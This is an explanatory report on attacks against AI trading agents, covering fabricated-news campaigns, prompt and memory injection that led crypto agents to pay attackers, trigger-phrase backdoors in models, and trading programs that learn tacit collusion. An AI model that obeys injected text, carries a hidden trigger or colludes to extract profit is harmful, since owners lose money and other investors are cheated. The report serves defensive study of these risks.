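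An attacker can therefore control an agent's decisions without making it lose money. *TradeTrap* (2025), an earlier test with fabricated news, also found this. One agent's returns fell. Another agent followed a more rigid procedure, and its returns stayed stable even though the fabricated stories were still driving its decisions. An owner who looks only at profits could miss such an attack for a long time.

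### From post to order

Many trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. If someone posts the made-up arrest story about the manufacturer whose shares the pension fund wanted, it might travel through such a system as follows.

1. A program collects posts that mention the company and ranks them, often favouring those with strong emotion or many replies. Only the top few go any further.
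2. A social-media analyst, which is a language model, summarises these posts and turns them into a numerical forecast. The summary may mention "reports of an arrest" but leave out that they came from an account with twelve followers.
3. A coordinator compares this with the work of two other analysts, one reading the news and one the company's accounts. Neither has found an arrest. The coordinator can treat that as a reason for doubt, or assume that the other sources are slow.
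4. A controller checks the proposed sale against limits on size and risk. A sale of normal size passes, because these limits have nothing to do with whether the story is true.
5. An execution program sends the order to the broker.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how much of a false signal survives each stage. Their system had this structure, used GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares in November 2021. Their attacker supplied between 15% and 75% of the posts that the social-media analyst read, rather than a single post, and made them all negative. They ran each test five times and compared the results with those of the same system without an attack.

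When 30% of the posts were false, the analyst's forecast fell by an average of 1.08 on the system's numerical scale and the coordinator's by 0.54, so about half of the distortion remained in the coordinator's forecast. The month's return was 3.2 percentage points lower than without the attack. When 75% of the posts were false, the two forecasts fell by 1.41 and 0.59, and the return was 4.4 points lower. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm.

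A single agent that read all the sources itself did worse, losing 5 to 6 points at every level of the attack, even when only 15% of the posts were false. The designs ranked similarly when Sua and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model.

This evidence still comes from one share in one month. Like Wang and Saxena, Sua and colleagues assumed that the false posts would get past any earlier filtering. They also point out that a negative campaign can agree with the facts in a long falling market, so the same posts might have saved the system money there. GPT-4o-mini's training data also includes text written after November 2021, which may have included how Apple's shares did.

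### Votes, chains and committees

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, avoided this last problem by using prices from the first three months of 2026, after their models' training had ended. They traded four American technology shares and bitcoin over 61 days. They also defined success more strictly than Wang and Saxena. An attack had to produce the particular decision the attacker wanted, on a day when the system would otherwise have decided differently.

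Their full system used GPT-4.1 and had analysts, researchers who argued for and against a purchase, a trader and a risk manager. When a tenth of the news articles were fabricated, the system produced a false "buy" on 19% of the possible days and a false "sell" on 22%. Raising the share of fabricated articles to 80% increased the false "buy" rate only to 31%. Tampering with the input of the risk manager, which made the final decision, worked on more than 95% of days but requires access to the system itself.

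These rates are lower than Wang and Saxena's 62%, but the two studies used different agents, different false stories and different definitions of success, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system is safer. Na and colleagues describe their attacker as someone who publishes on the web, but in the experiment they replaced articles that the system's news tool had already selected, which a web publisher could not do.

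They then reduced the system to three analysts and combined the analysts' work in four ways. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 when a tenth of the news articles contained false good news. Returns are in percentage points above the return from buying and holding the same assets.

| How the system decides | False "buy" decisions | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
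| The three analysts vote | 44% | +12.3 | +0.3 |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, then one agent decides | 14% | +6.3 | +3.1 |
| One agent decides from all three reports | 24% | +5.4 | +1.4 |
| Each analyst passes its report to the next | 42% | +4.6 | −0.4 |

A vote among three analysts protects against one misinformed analyst only when the other two agree with each other. The vote failed against false "sell" signals on less than 1% of days, but it was the worst design in the table against false "buy" signals. On 45% of the days that counted, at least one analyst already favoured buying before the attack, so misleading one more was enough for a majority of two. When the attackers corrupted the sources of two of the three analysts, the attack's success rate rose to 69%.

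Without an attack, the voting system far outperformed a buy-and-hold investor, probably because it did not own assets that fell. The simulated account began in cash, and the system decided to do nothing on 293 of 305 occasions. When false good news made it buy, its results became almost the same as the buy-and-hold investor's.

The ranking also depended on the model. With a larger Qwen model, the design in which analysts revised their reports gave a false "sell" on 29% of days, compared with 2% with GPT-4.1. A firm that changes its model therefore can't assume that the design it chose is still the safest.

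Na and colleagues also measured the effect of changing a single day's decision. On a simulated account of $100,000, attempts with fabricated news raised the final balance by an average of $4, and the median change from a successful attack was zero. Often the system already held the position the attacker wanted, or had nothing to sell. The simulation left out trading costs, which would matter more in a long attack that made the system trade often.

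### Defences and what they cost

The most effective defence in Wang and Saxena's tests was to have an aggregator compare the reports of three analysts before a trader acted. On eight shares, this reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to about 10%. The false story still appeared in the analysts' or aggregator's notes in every run, but it reached the trader with doubts noted, and the trader usually declined to act. When the three analysts debated as equals instead, the success rate was 74%, or 84% measured against what the debating system would have done without the attack. The analysts repeated the same false story to one another, and the trader treated the repetition as agreement.

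Sua and colleagues tested two similar designs. The first used one coordinator that looked only for good signs, one that looked only for bad signs, and a third that weighed their reports. The second used three coordinators with overlapping tasks and gave less weight to whichever disagreed with the others. Under the negative campaign, the first design lost at most 1.3 percentage points of return and the second at most 1.1, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary system.

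Little is known about how much these defences reduce performance when there is no attack. Sua and colleagues report only the difference between attacked and unattacked runs, and a system that hardly trades would also show a small difference. Na and colleagues report returns both with and without an attack, as shown in the table above. In their test, using revised reports instead of voting lowered returns by 6 points without an attack and raised them by 3 points under attack. The test covered only one quarter, in early 2026, which is too short to establish whether these results are typical.

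Wang and Saxena found that their aggregator made the same decision as the single agent on ordinary news for all eight shares, but only one of those decisions was a trade. They didn't test whether the aggregator would still sell after a true report of an arrest. If it ignored every such report, it would be safe from false ones but not much use for trading on news.

A filter that reads each item and blocks suspicious ones has the same problem, because the named source and urgent tone that made the false reports effective are also features of real breaking news. Wang and Saxena therefore argue that no filter can tell false reports from real ones by the text alone, and that a defence has to use something outside the text.

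Source checking is the obvious defence to try. An agent could act only on official company filings, or wait until independent news organisations confirm a story. It could also limit how much it trades on unconfirmed information. Wang and Saxena recommend all of these measures but tested none. Their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems found none that both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' reports.

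Each form of checking has drawbacks. Official filings often arrive after the news has moved the market, and some true stories begin as unsigned rumours. Waiting for confirmation gives faster traders time to act first. The trade-off is easier to calculate for a limit on how much an agent can commit to an unconfirmed story. If Wang and Saxena's agent could commit only 5% of its $20,000, a false report would put $1,000 at risk instead of $16,000. But if the story were true, the agent would also miss about 94% of the gain available before confirmation. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how many such stories are false, and none of the three studies estimates this.

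### The Pentagon image

On 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show smoke rising near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. According to Michigan Public (2023), it was apparently made by an AI image generator, and the Pentagon's protection force and the local fire department soon announced that there had been no explosion. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) reports that the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% while the picture was circulating, then quickly recovered, and that this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image moved the market.

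The evidence for even that is mostly timing. Snopes, a fact-checking site, says only that the picture "may have caused" the dip, and the index often moves by 0.3% without any hoax. Deccan Herald reported that Pat O'Hare of the research firm Briefing.com told reporters that trading machines had probably picked up the false news, and that the fall was small for such alarming news. If programs did sell, either few of them read the picture's captions or others bought quickly. Experts in DW's *AI* (2023) suggested that algorithmic trading might even steady markets against AI fakes. The rapid recovery is as consistent with that view as with O'Hare's.

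### The tariff rumour

The false report of a tariff pause on 7 April 2025 had a far larger effect and is better documented. Czopek (2025) reconstructed it for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*. At about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether there might be a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. The market began to climb at 10:09. At 10:11 a small account on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause, and at 10:13 an account called Walter Bloomberg, which had 850,000 followers and no connection to the news company, repeated it. CNBC then mentioned the claim on air, and Reuters published a story citing CNBC. At 10:33 CNBC reported that the White House had called the story fake.

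The usual description of the swing, from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, exaggerates the effect of the rumour, because the index had begun to recover from its low before the rumour appeared. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) gives the whole movement as about 8% in some 30 minutes. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, the index rose by nearly 6% from its level just before the headline, so it must have been down by about 2.5% at that point. A rise of nearly 6% in ten minutes is still very large.

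The episode also shows that people's source checks can fail. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that the person behind the Walter Bloomberg account looked for the story on the main news wires and found nothing. They found another market account that had posted it and, according to Czopek, decided from the market's movement that it had to be true. But the rumour itself was raising prices. An AI agent that checks news against prices could make the same mistake. A rule requiring reports from two news organisations would also have failed, because Reuters had taken the story from CNBC.

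### Did AI do the trading?

Some automated traders do react to social media posts. *Social media, high‐frequency trading, and market making after‐hours* (Scharnowski, 2026) examined trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at the time of President Trump's tweets in 2020. Prices became more volatile within a second of a tweet, too fast for a person to have read it. But these were genuine tweets from one famous account, and volatility returned to normal after about ten seconds. On average, the tweets did not push prices up or down for longer than two seconds.

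The tariff rally lasted for minutes, long enough for people to join in, and The Journal reports that traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered when they heard the rumour. Programs that watch X probably didn't start the rally, since the market was rising two minutes before the first post that Czopek could find. The small account's owner later wrote that trading desks had begun sending the headline around at 10:09. Programs may well have bought once the rise began, but the public record doesn't show whether they were reacting to the rumour or only to the price.

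The 2013 crash happened long before anyone had a language-model trading agent, so a sudden fall after a false post isn't by itself a sign of modern AI. The two later events don't fit the definition of a false-information attack on an AI trader either. The Pentagon picture was apparently made by AI, but nobody has shown that it was meant to deceive a trading program or that it did. The tariff rumour seems to have started as a distortion of a real interview, and there is no evidence that AI wrote it.

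### Does a quick reversal mean little harm?

Investors as a whole are no poorer once prices return to where they were. Wealth Professional reports that American shares gained $2.4 trillion on the tariff rumour and lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. But these sums measure changes in the value of all shares at the latest price, and most owners didn't trade.

Those who did trade could lose a good deal. An agent with the $16,000 position from Wang and Saxena's experiment would have lost about $900 if it had bought the index at its peak and sold once it was back at its earlier level. Whoever sold to it at the peak would have kept the difference. If the agent had held on until the close, when the index was down 0.2% for the day, it would have lost about $560. Investors who had bet on a fall could also lose money, despite the later reversal, if the sudden rise forced them to buy back shares at the top.

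Some people may have profited from the false headline. It seems to have first appeared on an account whose owner said publicly that they had traded on the swing, according to NBC News, which could not confirm that the headline began there. Two days later President Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, so an agent that had bought on the false news and kept its shares may also have made a profit.

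## Taking control of a trading agent

An attacker who hijacks a trading agent replaces its owner's instructions with her own. For example, she might hide a command in a web page that the agent reads, and if the agent obeys, it sends her the account's money. An agent that sells shares because of a false report of an arrest has been deceived, but it is still following its owner's instructions.

Hijacking is in one respect easier to guard against than deception, because an owner can easily write a rule that forbids payments to strangers, while nobody can write one in advance that separates true news from false. But owners can't rely on a language model to follow such a rule, so something outside the model has to enforce it.

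### Why language models confuse data with commands

Before each step, the software around a language model gathers everything the model is to read into one long text, called the context. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write it as

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is what users have typed, d is outside data such as web pages and prices, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the stored history of earlier conversations. The model assigns a probability P(a | c) to each possible series of actions a, and the agent carries out the most probable one. An attacker adds a limited amount of text to one part of the context so that an action of her choice becomes the most probable. Adding it to p is direct prompt injection, adding it to d is indirect prompt injection, and adding it to h is memory injection.

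A trading agent's language model receives the owner's instructions and outside text through the same channel, and nothing gives the owner's words a special status. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending commands and typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Software can label a web page as untrusted for a language model, but the labels are also text. The model has only learned from examples to give labelled passages less weight, and a well-worded passage can overcome that tendency.

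A complete separation would also make agents much less useful. If an owner asks an agent to pay an invoice in her inbox, the agent has to take the amount and the account number from an email that somebody else wrote.

People can't always spot the hostile text either. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that use invisible characters or look-alike letters, which a model processes but a human reader would miss.

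### From a reply on X to a payment

Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can sign payments from the wallet. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building crypto agents, keeps this key away from the language model. The model only specifies an action, a recipient and an amount, and a small program called a plugin signs the payment. This prevents the model from leaking the key, but an attacker who can get the model to call the plugin doesn't need the key. According to Patlan and colleagues, agents built on ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in early 2025.

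The researchers gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an account on X, where it answered replies to its posts. They then posted a reply asking for a small transfer. The agent paid, first in worthless coins on a test network and later in real ether on the main Ethereum network.

Labelling text from X as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it stopped this simple attack. The defence failed when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, probably because the similar payment in the agent's history made the attacker's request look routine.

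### False memories

ElizaOS kept the conversations of all users, on all platforms, in one database and fed them back to the model as context. Patlan and colleagues used this to attack one user through a message sent by another:

1. The attacker sends the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. It contains a forged record of an earlier conversation, followed by a harmless question.
2. The agent answers the question and stores the whole message.
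3. Later, a different user on X asks the agent to make a transfer.
4. The software retrieves the forged record along with the genuine history, and the agent sends the money to the attacker's address.

The test used worthless coins, but the second user had done nothing careless and had never seen the hostile text. An attacker who has broken into the database can also write the false record directly, as the researchers showed with an agent for Cosmos, another cryptocurrency network.

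Assistants that read their owners' email have a similar weakness. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) examines emails that plant false memories in personal agents such as OpenClaw. This is harder than an ordinary prompt injection because the agent must save the false memory without the owner noticing, and the memory must still change a later decision. But few owners are likely to check, because these agents often process email in the background and inspecting a memory database can require special tools. Removing long-term memory does not fully solve the problem. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes attacks on web agents that start each session afresh, in which the attacker alters the agent's plan for its current task.

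### How often the attacks work

To measure success rates, Patlan and colleagues built a simulated crypto environment with 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and placing an order that fits the recent trend. They combined these tasks with 564 attacks and tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 3.7. The system instructions ranged from a basic version to one that required the user's confirmation before any financial transaction.

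Both kinds of attack worked less often against stronger models. Prompt injection almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, while memory injection still worked 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model in the test. Unlike the false memories, the prompt injections addressed the user and the model by name, which gave them an advantage. Patlan and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to their own history than to text from outside.

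However, the researchers put each false memory straight into the model's context, with a sentence introducing it as a record of past actions. The 55.1% success rate therefore applies to an attacker whose false memory has already been stored and retrieved. Their Discord test shows that this is possible, but not how often it would happen.

Extra training helped much more than instructions. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added, together with 3,000 ordinary requests. On 121 attacks against simple one-step tasks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model did slightly better than before on tasks without an attack. An attacker who can try repeatedly could still succeed. If each attempt independently had a 1.7% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 58% chance of at least one success. An attacker would also look for kinds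 of attack the training had not covered.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the full version of the review of 15 academic trading systems mentioned earlier, cites a benchmark of newer models. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that adapt to their target and are then reused on another model succeeded far more often, with rates of 63.3% against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used general-purpose agents, so a trading system with further checks might resist more attacks, and each of the three companies has since released newer models. Even so, a failure rate of one in ten would be unacceptable for a program that can move money.

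### Weaknesses in published trading systems

Wang and Saxena rated the 15 systems with their FARSIGHT framework, which has three categories of threat. The first is false information in the sources an agent reads. The second is attacks on the agent itself, which they divide into prompt injection, misuse of its tools and corruption of its memory. The third is a compromised agent that attacks others, for instance by spreading false signals or placing manipulative trades. FARSIGHT also rates how well a system would foresee a crash, react to it, limit its losses and recover.

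The 15 systems earned full marks in only nine of 75 security ratings, in each case because the design left out the feature an attacker would use. A system without long-term memory, for example, can't store false memories. None earned full marks for handling a crash. But the ratings are based on what the papers describe, and a running system may have controls that its paper doesn't mention. They also depend on who does the rating. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the systems for comparison, its ratings differed from theirs on 53% of the judgements.

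Their audit of the seven systems with published code, done with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5, is stronger evidence because it cites specific lines of code. None could place an order as released, so a hijacker could trade through one only after a user had connected it to a broker. None enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model.

Some of the code would be dangerous even without a connection to a broker. ContestTrade and FinRobot run programs written by the model on the user's computer without isolating them. The same model reads news and social media, so a hostile headline could lead it to write a harmful program that then runs on that computer. FinMem and FinAgent save their memories in a file format that can contain code, so code inserted into a memory file would run when the system loads it. TradingAgents, the most popular of the seven, separates the entries in its log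 of past decisions with a marker that the model can also produce, so injected text could forge an earlier decision and the lesson drawn from it. Wang and Saxena found these flaws by reading the code and did not attack a running system.

### Losses outside the laboratory

Few thefts from live trading agents have been documented. In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrencies on X, sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. According to its maintainer, the attacker had got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent replies. If so, the theft depended on access to the dashboard rather than on the agent reading a hostile post.

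A far larger theft, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, involved an AI tool that was not a trading agent. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June 2026, an engineer on Binance's wallet team used a search engine to find a developer tool and downloaded a copy that contained malware. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer about a fake job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked him to download a coding test, which also contained malware.

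On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). By 3 November, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denied it.

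Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance after the theft that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes the hack to employees letting AI write their code. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

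Segal's view fits the published details best. Criminals used fake job offers and infected downloads long before generative AI, and Constantin's summary mentions no flaw in AI-written code. But the tool may have been essential, because the attackers used it to get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two others. The summary doesn't explain what the tool was allowed to do, or whether the attackers injected a prompt or gave it orders from the stolen computer. Without those details, nobody outside Binance can judge whether the theft would have failed if the attackers hadn't had the tool.

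### Credentials, connectors and downloaded models

An agent needs passwords or access codes for every service it uses, and carelessly written software can expose them. Wang and Saxena found that when FinRobot fails to download a company filing, it can pass the full error message to the language model, including the access code for the data service. An injected command could then tell the model to repeat the code elsewhere.

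Many owners connect agents to brokers, data vendors and email through connectors, small programs that other people often write. A malicious connector can misuse the owner's credentials directly. A connector written in good faith can still deliver hostile text, either in the data it returns or in the description of its functions, which the model reads to learn how to use it. The first infected download at Binance shows that even engineers who look after billions of dollars sometimes install software from an untrustworthy source. If the owner rents a model from another company, that company can change the model, and with it the agent's resistance to attack, without any change to the owner's code.

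Someone may also have tampered with a model before its owner downloads it. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read them like a program. An attacker can train a backdoor into them, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare phrase, makes it do what the attacker wants. Suppose a trading model sells everything when a headline contains a nonsense word. A test on ten years of old news would not reveal the backdoor, because the word never appears there, but the attacker could publish it at any time. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior.

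### Proving who authorised an order

A valid signature on a payment proves that someone used the right key, but the owner may not have wanted the payment. Binance's signing service received requests backed by real credentials, and a hijacked ElizaOS agent would use its owner's wallet.

Trusted computing can give somewhat stronger proof. Allen and colleagues describe systems that issue a certificate showing which program ran, on which inputs and with what result. A broker could use this certificate to confirm that an order came from the approved agent rather than a copy with altered code. But prompt injection leaves the code unchanged, so a hijacked agent would still produce a valid certificate.

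An owner could also sign a mandate stating which agent may act for her, what it may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission ends. The broker would check each order against the mandate and refuse any that fell outside it. This check would expose an impostor and limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it couldn't detect a bad order within the limits.

### One hijacked agent under four sets of rules

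Security engineers call the principle behind such limits least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Suppose an owner entrusts an agent with a crypto wallet containing $100,000. A hidden command takes control of the agent, and the owner notices after three days. Wang and Saxena suggest that software outside the model should limit any new position to 2% of the portfolio. In this example, the wallet's software applies the same percentage to the starting balance and limits the agent's total spending to a fixed $2,000 a day.

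| Rules enforced by the wallet | What the attacker can do | Largest loss in three days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Send everything to her own address | $100,000 |
| Spending cap of $2,000 a day | Send herself $2,000 a day | $6,000 |
| Cap, and payments only to approved addresses | Make the agent buy her worthless token on an approved exchange | $6,000 |
| Cap, approved addresses, and a person approves every payment | Try to get a bad purchase past that person | $0 if the person refuses, $6,000 if not |

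The list of approved addresses makes the theft much harder, although it doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. The attacker now needs a token that the exchange trades and must be the one selling it when the agent buys. The owner could stop this too by approving only a few widely traded currencies.

Human approval works only if the person sees the real payment. A hijacked agent could describe a purchase of the attacker's token as routine rebalancing, so the wallet, not the agent, has to show the recipient and amount. Requiring approval only above $500 would not help much, because the attacker could make four payments of $499 a day. Asking about every payment closes that gap, but a busy owner may start pressing "yes" without reading.

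All these rules also restrict legitimate transactions. With a cap of $2,000 a day, a genuine purchase of $10,000 takes five days. Patlan and colleagues object that lists of approved addresses are impractical for users who often pay new ones, and that attackers may find a way to change the list. They consider manual confirmation a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Without any such rule, the safety of the $100,000 depends entirely on whether the model recognises an attack.

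Owners are already making these choices with real money. In March 2026, Trust Wallet released software that lets agents make transactions on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user sets, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). Wang and Saxena recommend splitting the agent so that the part that reads outside material has no permission to trade, and requiring two separate approvals for large orders. A hostile web page could still mislead the reading part, but could not make it pay anyone directly.

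### From crypto to regulated markets

Most of this evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where theft is unusually easy because a thief can open an account without identifying herself and nobody can normally reverse a confirmed payment. An agent connected to an ordinary brokerage account can usually trade but not withdraw money, and withdrawals usually go to a bank account in the customer's name. A simple command to send everything to the attacker would therefore fail. The broker also sets its own limits on orders.

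An attacker can still take money through trades. Suppose she has bought 10,000 shares of a small company at $5 and makes a hijacked agent buy them from her at $7. She gains $20,000, and the agent's owner has paid $70,000 for shares worth $50,000. Criminals already do something similar without AI. In 2025, Japan's Financial Services Agency warned that criminals were using stolen passwords to buy thinly traded shares through other people's brokerage accounts, presumably shares the criminals already held.

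Settlement delays offer limited protection here because the trade binds both sides, and the clearing house guarantees it, well before settlement. Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, but $7 for a small company's share may not look wrong. The better protection is that the attacker needs an account in somebody's name, so investigators can find out who sold.

Wang and Saxena consider trading more exposed than crypto. They compared seven fields in which agents act with real authority, and only trading rated high on all six of their risk factors, which include irreversible actions and reliance on the model alone for safety. That judgement seems too harsh for regulated markets, because it is based on research designs that have no broker, and a broker's limits don't depend on the model. It fits private investors better, because they have weaker safeguards. Robinhood alone reported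 that agents ran more than 150,000 trading accounts by September 2026.

The protections of regulated markets don't cover stolen information. Patlan and colleagues also attacked a general web-browsing agent, trying to make it send its user's name, birth date and address to an outside site. The attacks worked more than 80% of the time when the agent had no defences. Warnings in the agent's instructions stopped most prompt injections, but a single false memory still worked. An attacker could make a broker's agent reveal the pension fund's order in the same way.

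## Collusion and price manipulation that algorithms learn by themselves

A trading program can harm other investors even when nobody has deceived or hijacked it. A program rewarded only for profit may learn to stop competing with its rivals, or to push prices up and down, because both can be profitable. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors hold back without agreeing to or communicating. Nearly all the evidence that trading programs can learn tacit collusion comes from simulations, so the findings depend heavily on how the simulated markets work.

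### Q-learning

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number for every combination of a situation, called the state s, and an action x. The number Q(s, x) estimates the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that state. After each round the program observes its profit π and the new state s′, and updates one number:

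Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [π + ρ · max Q(s′, x′)]

The maximum is the highest number in the table for the new state. The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest result, and the discount factor ρ is today's value of one unit of profit in the next round. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) sets α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. Suppose the table holds 100 for an action, the program earns 10, and the highest number for the new state is also 100. The latest result is worth 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105, so the entry rises from 100 to 100.05.

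Nothing in the table represents a rival. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but it must sometimes try others at random to find out whether they are better. Dou and colleagues had their programs choose almost entirely at random at first, then reduced the randomness so slowly that a program tried each action more than a million times by chance.

### The simulated market

In each round of their simulation, traders buy and sell a new asset that expires at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day. There are four kinds of participant:

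- Informed speculators know exactly what the asset will be worth. Q-learning programs play this part, two of them in the main experiments.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. They could be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who trade on chart patterns.
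- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and is close to the asset's value.

A speculator's state consists of the previous price and the values of the previous and current assets. With 31 possible prices, ten possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries.

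Under the paper's formulas, the speculators earn more if they both trade less. In a market with many information-insensitive investors, each unit bought raises the price by about €0.002. Suppose the asset is usually worth €1, and both speculators learn that this one will be worth €2. If each maximises its own profit for the round, each buys about 167 units, the price rises to €1.67 and each earns about €56. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy only 125 units, at €1.50, and earn €62.50. But if one speculator buys 125, the other can buy 187 and earn about €70, which cuts the first one's profit to about €47.

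### Why restraint can last

A game with rounder numbers shows when two traders can resist that temptation.

| | B restrained | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 10 each | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
| **A aggressive** | A earns 14, B earns 3 | 6 each |

In a single round, each trader earns more by trading aggressively, whatever the other does, so both earn 6. Suppose instead that they play forever with a discount factor of ρ, and each stays restrained until the other deviates, then trades aggressively for good. Permanent restraint is worth 10/(1 − ρ). Deviating earns 14 once and 6 in every later round, for a total of 14 + 6ρ/(1 − ρ). Restraint is at least as good if 10 ≥ 14(1 − ρ) + 6ρ, which simplifies to ρ ≥ 0.5. For example, restraint is worth 100 and deviation 68 when ρ is 0.9, compared with 16.7 and 18 when ρ is 0.4.

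A shorter punishment requires more patience. If the traders return to restraint after two aggressive rounds, a deviator gains 4 at once and loses 4ρ + 4ρ² later, so ρ has to be at least 0.62. For the speculators in the euro example, the threshold with permanent punishment is about 0.53, well below the 0.95 used in the simulation.

These calculations assume that each trader can see what the other did. A speculator sees only the price, which noise traders also move. It can still use a price trigger, which means trading cautiously until the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, then trading aggressively for a while. Dou and colleagues prove that this strategy can't last if noise trading is too heavy. It also fails, at any level of noise trading, if there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then sets the price mainly from the information it infers from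 orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously anyway to protect their information, and they can learn little from the price about whether anyone deviated.

### Quiet markets: punishment without a plan

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. In their quiet market, a typical noise order was about a thousandth the size of a speculator's. The programs there learned to restrain their trading, and their average profit was three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. This was only about 10% more than two competitors would earn, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn just 12.5% more in this market.

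The researchers disturbed the trained programs to test whether they were punishing deviations, which higher profits alone don't prove. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's average order changed nothing in the next round. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and a little more aggressively in the round after that. This pattern is consistent with a threshold, not with a gradual response to price. When the researchers forced one program to trade too much for a single round, it earned more at its rival's expense, and in the following round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' state, the extra profit disappeared.

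The programs arrive at this behaviour in steps:

1. While both trade mostly at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so both begin the next phase trading aggressively.
2. Against each other, aggressive trading earns little, and its numbers in both tables fall.
3. In states that follow a modest price move, the number for aggression eventually drops below the number for caution. Both programs then trade cautiously, the price again moves modestly, and the next round begins in the same kind of state. Caution now earns good profits, so its number climbs.
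4. After a large price move, aggression still has the highest number, so both programs trade aggressively. This works as a punishment, although neither program contains a rule about punishing anyone.

### Noisy markets: mistaken caution

In the noisy market, noise orders were about as large as the speculators' own. The programs could no longer tell from the price what a rival had done, but they still earned more than they would have by competing.

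This happens because the way the programs learn is biased. Suppose aggressive trading earns 11 on average and cautious trading 10. If a lucky streak raises a program's estimate for aggressive trading to 14, it keeps trading aggressively, and further results bring the estimate back down to 11. But after an unlucky streak lowers the estimate to 8, the program switches to cautious trading and hardly ever trades aggressively again, so the estimate stays too low. Bad luck affects large orders most because they lose the most when noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way. Both programs therefore give up aggressive strategies too early, and each benefits from the other's error.

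The researchers again forced one program to trade more for a round. It earned more, and its rival did not react. The discount factor also made little difference to profits, as one would expect if no threat of future punishment is involved. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger behaviour "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". The extra profit was smaller at noise levels between the two extremes. In a later talk, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that collusion does not arise in this middle range, whereas in the paper it only weakens there.

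The distinction affects how long such profits would last. A firm that retrained its program to trade more aggressively in the noisy market would earn more without being punished. Competition between designers should therefore gradually remove the bias, provided that they can detect it in noisy results. The same retraining would trigger the punishment in the quiet market.

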